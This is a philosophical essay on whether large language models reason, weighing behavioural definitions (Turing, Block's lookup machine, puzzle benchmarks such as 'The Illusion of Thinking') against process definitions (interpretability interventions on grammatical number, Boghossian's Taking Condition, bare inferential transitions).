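# Defining reasoning in large language models by behaviour or by internal mechanism, and what it means for a model to "use" a representation

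## The two questions and the concepts they need

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing how likely each possible next word is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", a good model rates "are" as much more likely than "is". *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that linguists test models on such sentences because a program that simply matched the verb to the nearest noun, here the singular "cabinet", would choose the wrong verb.

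Suppose two people watch a model produce the verb "are". One says the model worked out that the subject is plural. The other says it only continued a pattern from its training text. They could agree on every verb it produces in a thousand more sentences and still disagree about how it produces them.

Both observers can cite evidence. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that models generally pick the right verb form, even across nested clauses, but that their success varies with the particular nouns and verbs in the sentence, and that some models lean towards whichever form of a rare verb was more common in training. That looks like pattern-following, although people also make mistakes on some of the same sentences, if less often. In support of the first observer, Millière and Buckner describe an experiment with models whose training text always put subject and verb next to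 each other. Those models still chose the right verb when many words came between the two, which is hard to explain as memory for sentences. The second observer can reply that the models are still following a pattern, only a very general one, and then it is no longer obvious what the two observers disagree about.

The same thing happens with much harder tasks. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) explains that critics in 2021 called language models "stochastic parrots" to stress that the models mimic language by probability, without any understanding or reasoning. In May 2026 a model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that nobody denies such results, but researchers still argue about whether to call what produced them "reasoning". Choosing between "is" and "are" is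 hardly reasoning, but it is a useful example here because the task is small enough that researchers have examined how models do it internally.

### From text to the next word

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then replaces each token with a list of numbers. This initial list is the same wherever the token occurs, so "keys" gets the same numbers in a sentence about pianos as in one about cabinets.

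The numbers then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer revises them. Within a layer, a step called attention lets each position take in information from the positions before it, weighted by how relevant each one is in context. Another calculation then processes each position separately. The list of numbers at one layer and token position is called an activation. Each activation contains 3,584 numbers in one of the models studied in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026).

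After the last layer, the model takes the activation at the final position and computes from it a score for every token in its list. It turns the scores into probabilities:

P(next token | all the tokens so far)

To write a longer text, the model picks a token, adds it to the input and runs again. In the keys example, the model computes the verb from the numbers at the position of "cabinet", the last word, so the layers must have moved something about "keys" to that position. The dispute is about how to describe what they moved.

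During pretraining, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numerical settings that determine what each layer does) so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. This training, called next-token prediction, is how the model learns to handle plurals without anyone writing a rule for them into the program. The pretrained model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then turn it into something people can use through post-training, first on example conversations and then on human rankings of its responses.

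The most advanced models go through another training stage, in which they learn to write a chain of thought, often called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Each token of this text goes back into the input, so later computation can build on it. Millière and Buckner note that this lets a model solve problems that need more sequential steps than one pass through the layers can handle. Separate evidence bears on whether the written steps produce the answer in the way they appear to.

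### Good answers, or the right route to them?

Reasoning can be defined by behaviour or by process. On a behavioural definition, a system reasons if its outputs, over a wide enough range of situations, are those of a reasoner. On a process definition, it reasons only if a certain kind of internal process produces those outputs. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) describes the resulting disagreement. Some people think success on tasks that seem to need thought is enough to show that a model has the capacity, while others think no amount of success could show it, because they believe models succeed in the wrong way.

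Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, judges reasoning by the process that produces an output. The usual definitions describe reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically. Højer points out that training rewards a model for matching the statistics of its training text and does not enforce logical consistency. On this account, outputs that look logical reflect regularities in the data, and "reasoning" now refers to a format of output, the written-out steps, rather than a logical process.

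The premise about training seems right, but it supports less than Højer wants. A logical process could have developed even though training does not guarantee one. Millière and Buckner call the stronger inference the "redescription fallacy", which is concluding that a model only predicts tokens because developers trained it to predict tokens. The training objective does not fully describe what the system does, and post-training adds further objectives. So someone who holds a process definition has to find out what goes on inside the trained model rather than infer it from the training procedure.

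Part of the disagreement may be verbal, meaning that it would disappear if both sides stated their claims without the word "reasoning". Millière and Buckner suspect that much of the debate is like this. But even without the word, our two observers would still disagree about what happened between "keys" and "are".

### From a state that matters to a state the model uses

That remaining difference is about internal states. If a state inside the model carries the information that the subject is plural, and altering that state alone alters the verb, does the model *use* the state as a representation of the subject's number? Here, a representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be correct or incorrect about it. Engineers often use the word far more loosely. Harding (2023) notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that in machine learning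 any internal state of a network may count as a "representation", and in that sense the answer is trivially yes.

Researchers use two main tools to study a model's internal mechanism, probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, from a network's activations. An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation during processing, made to see what happens to the output. Because a probe is not part of the model, its success shows that the information can be extracted from the activations, but does not show whether later layers extract it.

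The results for grammatical number are unusually clear. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, searched the activations of six language models, from 124 million to 32 billion weights, and found a single direction in each that governs subject-verb agreement. A direction is one way the whole list of numbers in an activation can vary, like a dial that moves many of them at once. An activation's position along this direction predicts how strongly the model prefers plural to singular verbs. Given "The key next to the cabinets", one model assigned "is" a probability of 0.51 and "are" a probability of 0.06. When Schiffman flipped the direction, "is" fell to 0.01 and "are" rose to 0.75.

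The pattern held across all six models. Schiffman scored agreement as the probability that a plural prompt produces a stronger preference for plural verbs than a singular prompt does, so chance is 0.5. The score stayed at 0.91 or higher when only this direction was kept, but fell to 0.25 or lower when it was removed and 0.10 or lower when it was flipped. When Schiffman applied the change throughout a longer text, the models wrote things like "all men is created equal", and the errors extended well beyond the four verbs used to find the direction.

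Results like these invite an argument, and much of what follows turns on it:

1. An internal state carries information about X.
2. Changing that state changes the output as a change in X would.
3. So the model uses a representation of X.

Experimenters often infer in passing that a model uses a representation because changing the representation changes the model's predictions. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) allows this inference in its methods section, where the change is made by overwriting the representation. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reasons in the same way about a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Editing the network's internal state shifts its predictions towards moves that would be legal on the edited board.

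Few critics deny the first step, but they point out that it establishes little. In Yetman's example, a paper map of Toronto carries information about the streets and also about the type of ink at the factory that printed it, yet nobody thinks it represents the ink. A forum post, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, raises a different worry, which is that information alone provides no standard by which a state could be wrong, and that a state that cannot be wrong about anything does not represent anything.

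The weak point of the second step is the phrase "as a change in X would". Shih and colleagues show that an edit can produce the expected answer by pushing the model towards that answer, without changing the state from which the model computes. To check for this, they edited a stored value and tested whether the model applied the next operation to the new value, which it mostly did. Schiffman's result is open to a related doubt. Flipping the direction has the effect that a plural subject would have, but a direction that meant only "the coming verb should be plural" would have much the same effect. Schiffman reasonably takes the spread of errors to other kinds of word as a sign of a general number variable, but this doesn't settle whether the state represents the number of the subject or of the coming word.

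Most philosophical objections are to inferring the conclusion from the premises. Someone can accept both premises and say that they establish only a causal mediator, an internal state through which an input affects an output, whether or not it represents anything. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) says that an edit that reliably shifts behaviour identifies a "control handle", and that claiming the model represents the concept goes further. Yetman quotes the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that the representational theory of mind is turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind", which Ramsey considers empty. The word "use" is ambiguous in a similar way. A person can use a map of Toronto to find the station or to soak up spilled milk, but what the map shows about the streets matters only in the first case. Philosophers have made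 detailed proposals about what more a state needs to count as a representation in use.

Some authors' careful wording shows the gap. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) erased number information from the activations of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, and BERT then made more agreement errors. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) calls this strong evidence that BERT relies on the erased information. But it calls such studies preliminary evidence that language models *represent* syntactic features.

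The two questions are linked, but answering one does not answer the other. Many process definitions require steps from one representation to another, so a model with no representations could not reason under those definitions. A model with representations might still fail to meet them if it moved from one representation to the next by mere association. Under a behavioural definition, a model can reason regardless of the results of any intervention on its internals.

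### What depends on the answers

The most practical consequence is for predicting what a model will do with inputs that nobody has tried. Yetman compares a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 with a system that has a method for multiplying. The table is always right within its range but has no entry for 13 × 12, which the system could work out. A hypothetical example from Harding shows how the second question also bears on prediction. A model is told that "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and asked who was unwell. It answers "the patient", but when "she" is changed to "he", it answers "the doctor". If the model represents the doctor as male, the same mistake should appear in other sentences about doctors, and correcting that one internal state should remove it. If the mistake comes from a quirk of this wording, neither will happen.

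Researchers also differ about how much the process matters for trusting a model's answers. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to talk about what models can do. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, granted that a system can be valuable when nobody knows how it works, but added, "You want the right answer for the right reason". Each seems right about different cases. If a mathematician can check a proof line by line, how the model found it matters little. When nobody can check the answer, confidence has to rest on past successes, which are a good guide only if the process that produced them will also work on the new case.

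A final question is whether mental words such as "believes" or "understands" apply to models at all. Yetman thinks that the answer about representation bears on this but does not decide it, and Harding says explicitly that a representation in one component of a system is not yet an attitude of the whole. The first observer said that *the model* worked out that the subject is plural. Even if every step of the argument above held for Schiffman's direction, it would show that one part of the model represents number and another part uses it. Some philosophers would want much more before saying that the model had worked anything out.

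## Defining reasoning by what a system does

Defining reasoning by behaviour does not require knowing what happens inside a system between its input and its output. This approach is attractive because people already judge each other this way. Nobody inspects a colleague's brain before deciding that she can do algebra. But it is hard to say which responses count as those of a reasoner, and how wide a range of situations they have to cover.

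### From passing a test to having a capacity

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine in one room and a person in another, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Two years later Turing acknowledged that whether a machine could pass was not the same question as whether machines think, but he considered it close enough.

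In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block works out what a behavioural definition of intelligence would have to look like. He uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else, so his argument also applies to reasoning. The crudest definition equates being intelligent with passing a behavioural test. But then the test can never be wrong, and it makes no sense to ask whether a machine failed for some irrelevant reason or passed by luck. A better definition is that an intelligent system is *disposed* to pass, because a single result is then only evidence of whether the system is intelligent.

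The result still depends on the judge, who may mark down an intelligent machine for its machine-like style or be fooled by an unintelligent one. Block's example of the second problem is a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code. It picked out key words and returned stock replies, so a sentence mentioning "father" might get "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

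So Block drops the judge and defines conversational intelligence as a disposition to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that nobody actually made. The definition needs one more change, because people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid are not disposed to give sensible replies. They still have the capacity to, meaning that they would if their bodies worked and they wanted to. The strongest version of the behavioural view therefore defines intelligence as the *capacity* to respond sensibly to anything.

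Block allows, for the sake of argument, that someone could define "sensible" without mentioning intelligence. This is a big concession, because ordinary descriptions of behaviour often assume mental causes. In an example from edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, the same motions could be a throw or a dance to get ants off, depending on the mental cause. The concession is smaller in mathematics than in open conversation, because a checker can define a correct proof without reference to minds.

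### Taking ordinary descriptions literally

According to Millière and Buckner's summary, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) argue from the way people already talk about chatbots. People say that ChatGPT *answered* a question, and they reliably recognise when another person has answered one. Cappelen and Dever think this gives us a strong initial reason to take the description of ChatGPT literally. They also hold that only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question, so any reason to accept that ChatGPT answers questions is also a reason to accept that it has beliefs and intentions. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their conclusion, the "Whole Hog Thesis", that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent".

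Cappelen and Dever also deny that research on a model's internals is necessary or sufficient for detecting its mental states. They imagine a module that constrains what a brain does without taking part in the firing of its neurons. Someone who recorded only the neurons would never find the module, even though explaining how the brain works requires it.

The weak point is the claim that our everyday practice is reliable when we apply it to machines. Weizenbaum's secretary was following the same practice. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, explains why this practice might work for children and animals but not for language models. We take a child's passing a psychological test as a sign of intelligence partly because we know that children's brains resemble adults' brains. We know something similar, if weaker, about a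 crow that bends a piece of straw to get food out of a bottle. We have no such background knowledge about a language model, and we do know that it was trained on a huge amount of text from the internet, so the same test result is weaker evidence of intelligence. This seems right, but it only reduces the weight of each result, and the results can still add up.

Friedman and Duede (2026) make a more modest case for behaviour in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. Researchers who look for beliefs inside a model typically list the features that a belief should have and then search for an internal state that has them. Friedman and Duede object that different mental states can satisfy the same list. Suppose a lawyer treats her client as innocent for the purposes of a trial. Philosophers call this acceptance rather than belief. Like a belief, it guides what she says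 in court and has to fit with other things she accepts. But acceptance varies with what is at stake in a context, while belief stays the same across contexts and responds to evidence. We can tell them apart by changing the stakes or the evidence and watching what she does. A probe that sorts activations into "true" and "false" is too coarse to distinguish them.

Friedman and Duede take their best examples from a critique of neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues. One is that nobody who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would conclude that flight exists. Another concerns fish that find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. For years, researchers studied these fish by applying signals to the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that whole-body signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce narrow ones. When they tried narrow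 signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

These examples show that researchers often need to study behaviour to know which mechanism to look for. Someone who defines reasoning by its process can accept this, because it doesn't follow that the right behaviour is enough for reasoning. Friedman and Duede would mostly prefer to study what models do and set aside whether they have mental states.

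### Block's lookup machine

Block's main argument is that the right behaviour is not enough. It describes a machine that satisfies the strongest behavioural definition and plainly has no intelligence:

1. Fix the length of a conversation at, say, one hour. People can type only so many different strings of words in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous.
2. A team of programmers lists every possible conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
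3. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
4. The judge replies with C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

The machine can respond sensibly to anything the judge types. Yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever remark it makes. If that is right, whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour. Block calls this view psychologism.

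Block denies that he has simply given "intelligent" a new meaning, because the ordinary concept already allows a good performance to mislead us. In his example, Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves and playing them against the other. Once we learn this, we stop thinking that Jones is a genius, and we don't feel that we have changed what "intelligent" means.

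The argument seems sound, but its conclusion is narrow. Block excludes one way of producing behaviour and does not say which ways are acceptable. In Block's view, Martians whose minds work very differently from ours could still be intelligent, and denying this would be chauvinism. So someone who favours a behavioural definition could accept the argument and say that a system reasons if it behaves like a reasoner and is not looking up stored answers. Strictly speaking, that is no longer a behavioural definition, but it does not require logical rules or any other particular mechanism.

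### Is the machine too big to matter?

The obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block starts from an estimate of about 10^30 grammatical twenty-word English sentences and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred such sentences, which gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

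Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because a definition is supposed to hold for every possible system and one imaginary counterexample refutes it. The counterexample matters much less to someone who has an actual model and wants to know whether its good answers are *evidence* of reasoning. A blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), calls memorisation the best argument against behavioural tests but denies that any memorising machine could pass the Turing test.

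There are 10^20 whole numbers of up to 20 digits, counting zero, so a table for adding any two of them needs 10^20 × 10^20 = 10^40 entries. A model with ten trillion (10^13) weights, about three hundred times as many as the largest model in Schiffman's study of grammatical number, could store only one in every 10^27 of these answers, even on the very generous assumption that each weight could hold a complete answer. If the model got even a few randomly chosen 20-digit sums right, it could not be looking them up.

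Language models are not lookup machines in practice either. Millière and Buckner note that the models memorise some of their training text word for word, but also produce text that does not occur in it and can memorise only a limited amount.

However, a model that isn't using a table of answers may still be using a patchwork of shortcuts. Suppose a program works out each digit of a sum from the digits in that column and the three columns to its right, ignoring any carry from further away. Each step involves eight digits, so a table of 10^8 entries would be enough, which is small enough to fit in a model. A carry can pass through a column only if the two digits there add up to 9, which happens one time in ten, so carries rarely travel far. The program would therefore get more than 99% of random 20-digit sums right, but it would calculate 99,999 + 1 as 90,000.

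Block anticipated this kind of machine too, and suggested combining a smaller set of stored conversations with tricks like those in Weizenbaum's program. Such a hybrid might do as well as most people in a conversation test even if it were far from perfect, since people also misread questions, lose interest and ramble.

Some researchers in artificial intelligence would answer by redefining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the task. Block points out that this puts a condition on internal processing and so gives up the purely behavioural view. If a system only has to postpone exponential growth for long enough, some version of the lookup machine may also qualify as intelligent. If it has to avoid that growth altogether, people may not qualify, since our own minds may only postpone it. Block then describes a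 computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. It need not require exponentially growing resources, but Block thinks it would not be intelligent. This example is much less convincing than the lookup machine, because the computer stores no answers that somebody else thought of and would reproduce everything that goes on in your brain when you think.

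### Performance and competence

The faulty adding program shows why cognitive scientists distinguish performance from competence. Performance is how well a system does on a set of tasks, and competence is the underlying ability the tasks are meant to measure. Millière and Buckner describe performance as at best defeasible evidence of competence, meaning that further facts can overturn it. A model might do well because the test questions were in its training text, or because some superficial feature of the questions correlates with the right answer. It might also do badly for reasons unrelated to the ability, as when someone who knows how to add runs out of paper.

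The standard way to separate the two is to change the problem so that the ability would still lead to the right answer but a shortcut would not. Grzankowski recalls Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. Investigators tested Hans with and without blinkers, with and without a crowd, and with different people asking the questions. They found that his success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer. They could tell from his behaviour alone that he was responding to tiny, unintended cues from people.

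With language models, the alteration can be very small. One familiar trick question is whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Millière and Buckner report that models which solve advanced mathematics problems can still fail on variations of such questions. A model that has only learned the answer "they weigh the same" would give it even if the question mentioned two kilograms of feathers. According to Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell's group found that models did extremely well on a set of visual puzzles designed to test reasoning, but did so by using "surface-level" shortcuts.

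Comparing models' scores on different years of the same exam can suggest whether they have seen the questions before. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models on the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. People scored higher on the 2025 exam, which suggests that it was easier, but the models scored lower. One explanation is that the models' training text included questions from the 2024 exam.

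A behavioural definition of reasoning can still exclude Hans and the adding program, because both fail when the problem is altered, and an altered problem is just another test of behaviour. It is harder to say how wide a range of such tests a system must pass to count as reasoning.

### "The Illusion of Thinking" and the replies

Shojaee and colleagues, who did the work at Apple, pressed that question with four puzzles that they could make harder a step at a time while keeping the same basic rules:

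- In the Tower of Hanoi, the model moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^N − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, it swaps N red and N blue checkers along a line, which takes at least (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
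- In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models, which included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to write a chain of thought and then list their moves without using other software. A simulator checked every move. Shojaee and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with counterparts that do not write a chain of thought. They looked at 25 attempts per model at each level of difficulty and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

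On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which need at least 127 and 255 moves respectively.

As the reasoning models approached the point of collapse, they wrote shorter chains of thought, though most were well below their length limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference in the two puzzles where the researchers tried it, even though the model then only had to follow instructions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles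 are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. If so, the models' success depended more on familiarity with a puzzle than on the length of its solution.

One early critical reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argues that the tests confused an inability to reason with limits on output, and that the real question is whether the evaluations can "distinguish reasoning from typing". A model might have a correct method for the Tower of Hanoi and still not write out a thousand moves. The comment also objects that some of the puzzles had no solution and that the length of a solution is a poor measure of how hard it is to find. Its acknowledgements credit the model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

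The objection about unsolvable puzzles was correct for the largest River Crossing problems. With six or more pairs, the boat has to hold four people, and the test allowed only three. But most of the models had already collapsed at three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable cases in a revised version, along with Tower of Hanoi problems with more than twelve disks.

The researchers have a stronger answer to the objection about output limits. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, long before the model ran out of space. Long answers also give more chances for error, because a model normally picks each token partly at random. So the researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness turned off, and its accuracy still collapsed. The River Crossing result is the hardest for the critics to explain, since 11 moves take little space to write out.

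The experiment therefore seems to show a real limit in these models. Calling their reasoning an "illusion" is a stronger claim. A model that fails with eight disks may still have been reasoning when it succeeded with five, unless reasoning requires a method that works at any size. Someone who defines reasoning by behaviour could say that the models reasoned about small puzzles but not large ones.

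The limit may also be out of date. Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were "wrong", that they came from a quirk in how developers trained models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. But Bubeck works for OpenAI, which makes those models, and he was not reporting a re-test, since he said revisiting the results "would be interesting". Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who is much more sceptical, agrees that newer models appear to have pushed the limit back, though unevenly.

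### The record in 2026, and which system it belongs to

In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, the open problem of how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, given a fixed number of points. No lookup table could have contained the solution, because nobody had found it. Kambhampati does not dispute the achievement, but his working hypothesis is that such models perform "approximate retrieval", combining steps that resemble those in their training text until they have something a checker can confirm. This hypothesis is about process, so even if it were true, the model would still be reasoning on a behavioural definition, as long as the method worked on a wide enough range of problems.

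Results on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, are better evidence of a model's range than a single proof. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. In July 2025 the best score on the original 50 had been about 5%. If reasoning is defined by behaviour, this is strong evidence that the model can reason in mathematics, but it does not show how well the model would do in subjects where answers are harder to check.

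A different problem is that a model's score can depend on the software around it. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) published two scores for the model on the same day. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context (the text it works from). The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other companies' models.

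Both scores are correct, but they measure different systems. A behavioural definition judges a system by its inputs and outputs, so it can't be applied until someone has specified what the system includes. Friedman and Duede say that researchers studying a model's behaviour should vary conditions such as the available tools and the contents of the context. Some systems also include software that checks the model's work. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on Lean, a program that verifies proofs, whereas Bubeck indicated that OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem without it.

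The same issue lies behind Apple's decision not to let the models use other software. Critics asked why a model shouldn't write a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues replied that a teacher who makes a student integrate by hand already knows the answer and wants to find out what the student understands, so the student can't complain that software would give the answer at once. They added that a system can use tools effectively without understanding the problem. It is reasonable to test for understanding, but this argument is about how the model reaches its answer, and a strict behaviourist would score the model with its tools as another system.

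Block gives the example of a two-way radio, which replies sensibly to whatever you say into it, but only because there is a person at the other end. If we drew the boundary around the radio alone, we would credit it with that person's ability. The software around GPT-6 Astra may simply let the model use an ability it already had, as paper does for someone doing long division, or it may do some of the work itself. The two scores are compatible with either explanation. To decide which is right, we would have to find out what the model and the software each contribute.

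## Defining reasoning by the process inside

Block's lookup machine shows that at least one way of producing sensible answers isn't reasoning, but it leaves open which ways are. Process definitions try to fill that gap. A tiny argument with made-up nouns makes them easier to compare, because nobody can answer it from general knowledge:

*All blickets are daxes. This is a blicket. So it is a dax.*

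Suppose four systems all reach the right conclusion:

- A lookup table stores the text of the two premises, with "it is a dax" written next to it.
- An associative network has met blickets and daxes together so often that activating "blicket" also activates "dax".
- A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by formal rules, has the rule "from *All F are G* and *x is F*, derive *x is G*". It puts "blicket" for F and "dax" for G.
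- A person reads the premises, sees that they support the conclusion and accepts it for that reason.

### Seeing that the premises support the conclusion

The philosopher Paul Boghossian gives the most demanding definition in *What is inference?* (2012). In his example, you wake up and remember that it rained last night. You know that if it rained, the streets are wet, so you conclude that they are wet and choose your shoes accordingly. This takes almost no effort, but Boghossian regards it as a conscious and voluntary mental action, unlike the automatic processing by which you see which of two objects is further away. He restricts "inference" to reasoning of this kind, in which a person adds or gives up beliefs.

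Under Boghossian's Taking Condition, as quoted in Smithies's *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, inferring must involve the thinker "taking his premises to support his conclusion" and drawing the conclusion because of that. The condition is meant to separate inferring from having one belief merely cause another. Suppose a belief about blickets makes someone nervous, and whenever she is nervous she starts to believe that daxes are nearby. The first belief has caused the second, which may be true, but she hasn't inferred anything.

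Of our four systems, only the person satisfies the condition. The theorem prover applies its rule perfectly but does not take its premises to support its conclusion. Millière and Buckner point out that language models fail for the same reason if they have no beliefs, however good their answers are.

The main objection is that the condition seems to make inference impossible. It goes back to a puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1895:

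1. A person believes that all blickets are daxes and that this is a blicket.
2. To infer that this is a dax, she must also take those beliefs to support the conclusion. Suppose that this "taking" is a third belief: if all blickets are daxes and this is a blicket, then this is a dax.
3. She now has to get from three beliefs to the conclusion, so she must take all three to support it. That requires a fourth belief.
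4. The same thing happens again with four beliefs, and so on for ever. She never reaches the conclusion.

The regress arises even if taking the premises to support the conclusion is some kind of appreciation other than a belief. If every step of reasoning requires an appreciation of how the premises bear on the conclusion, then the step from the premises plus that appreciation to the conclusion requires a further appreciation, and so on.

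A similar regress may arise if inferring is following a rule, because the thinker apparently has to infer that the rule applies to the present case. Boghossian thinks that processes below the level of awareness could not stop it, at least for reasoning that a person consciously performs. Wright (2012), replying to him, agrees that this follows from the Taking Condition, and concludes that we should drop the condition. Smithies also wants to drop it, because he thinks it can't account for all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference, but he does not claim that it is incoherent.

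Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, continues to defend an "agential" conception, on which inferring is something a person does. Other defenders say that the taking does not come before the inference, because drawing a conclusion from premises already *is* representing them as supporting it. This stops the regress, but it makes the condition much less useful for deciding hard cases, since we would have to know whether a system had drawn a conclusion before we could say whether it had taken its premises to support one.

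### Rules built into the architecture

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, agree that inference is more than one thought causing another, but they think that people often infer without noticing. They cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, who showed people a sentence of the form "If p then q" for two and a half seconds. They then flashed "p" for a twentieth of a second, hidden between other images so that people were not aware of it. This made q easier to process, but flashing "q" did not make p easier to process. A mere association between p and q should work in both directions, so the result looks like an unconscious use of *modus ponens*, the rule for inferring "q" from "if p then q" and "p".

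Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call a step of this kind a *bare inferential transition*. A step from state A to state B qualifies if and only if:

1. A and B are "discursive", meaning that they have a right way of dividing into parts, as a sentence divides into words. A picture of a banana is not discursive, because you can cut it anywhere and each piece still shows part of the scene.
2. The system's architecture contains a rule whose "if" part fits A and whose "then" part fits B. They must fit because of how their parts are arranged, whatever those parts are about, except for logical words such as "if" and "not".
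3. Nothing else intervened to produce the step.

A rule belongs to the architecture if, other things being equal, whenever the system forms a representation that fits the rule's "if" part, it goes on to form one that fits the "then" part. The rule operates on the premises without the system having to represent it, so the definition avoids Carroll's regress, in which a rule that has to be consulted becomes one more premise.

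The theorem prover passes if its formulas count as thoughts. The lookup table also has a sort of rule, but it fails because that rule applies only to blickets and daxes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum give a similar example of a system built to go from "It is raining" to "The streets are wet". They say its rule is not logical because it applies only to rain and streets.

The associative network fails because it does not respond to reasons. If you learned that bananas were red and that somebody had been tricking you, you would stop inferring that a thing is yellow from its being a banana. An association between blickets and daxes does not go away when you learn that it has no basis. It weakens only if you repeatedly meet each without the other. We can therefore tell the network from the person by announcing that some blickets are not daxes and seeing what each does next.

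The definition is strict about some ordinary cases. Going from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" counts as inference only if the thinker also has the thought "if something is red, it is coloured". Otherwise it is an association. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept this and predict that any such step made without the extra thought will fade under the right conditioning. Being testable is a strength, but it seems odd to say that someone who knows what "red" means and moves straight to "coloured" has inferred nothing.

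Definitions based on internal process are more lenient about mistakes than definitions based on behaviour. A mind can have a built-in rule and still follow it only rarely, if something keeps interfering. The interference has to come from another system or a lower-level cause, such as a blow to the head, and not from the thinker's own beliefs and desires. Without that restriction, someone could explain away any failure to follow the rule as interference.

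### The same step whatever the subject

Representations in a language model are long lists of numbers, and it isn't clear that they divide into parts as sentences do. A definition that did not depend on format would be easier to apply. Millière and Buckner draw on a distinction by the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2023) that could supply one. A *content-specific* computation depends on what its inputs and outputs are about, as when a model has learned to produce "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". A non-content-specific computation applies the same procedure to any content, as modus ponens does whether the premises are about rain, blickets or prime numbers.

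We can apply this distinction by replacing the nouns with made-up ones. The lookup table has no entry for "All wugs are feps; this is a wug", and the associative network has no link between "wug" and "fep", but the theorem prover and the person can still infer that the wug is a fep.

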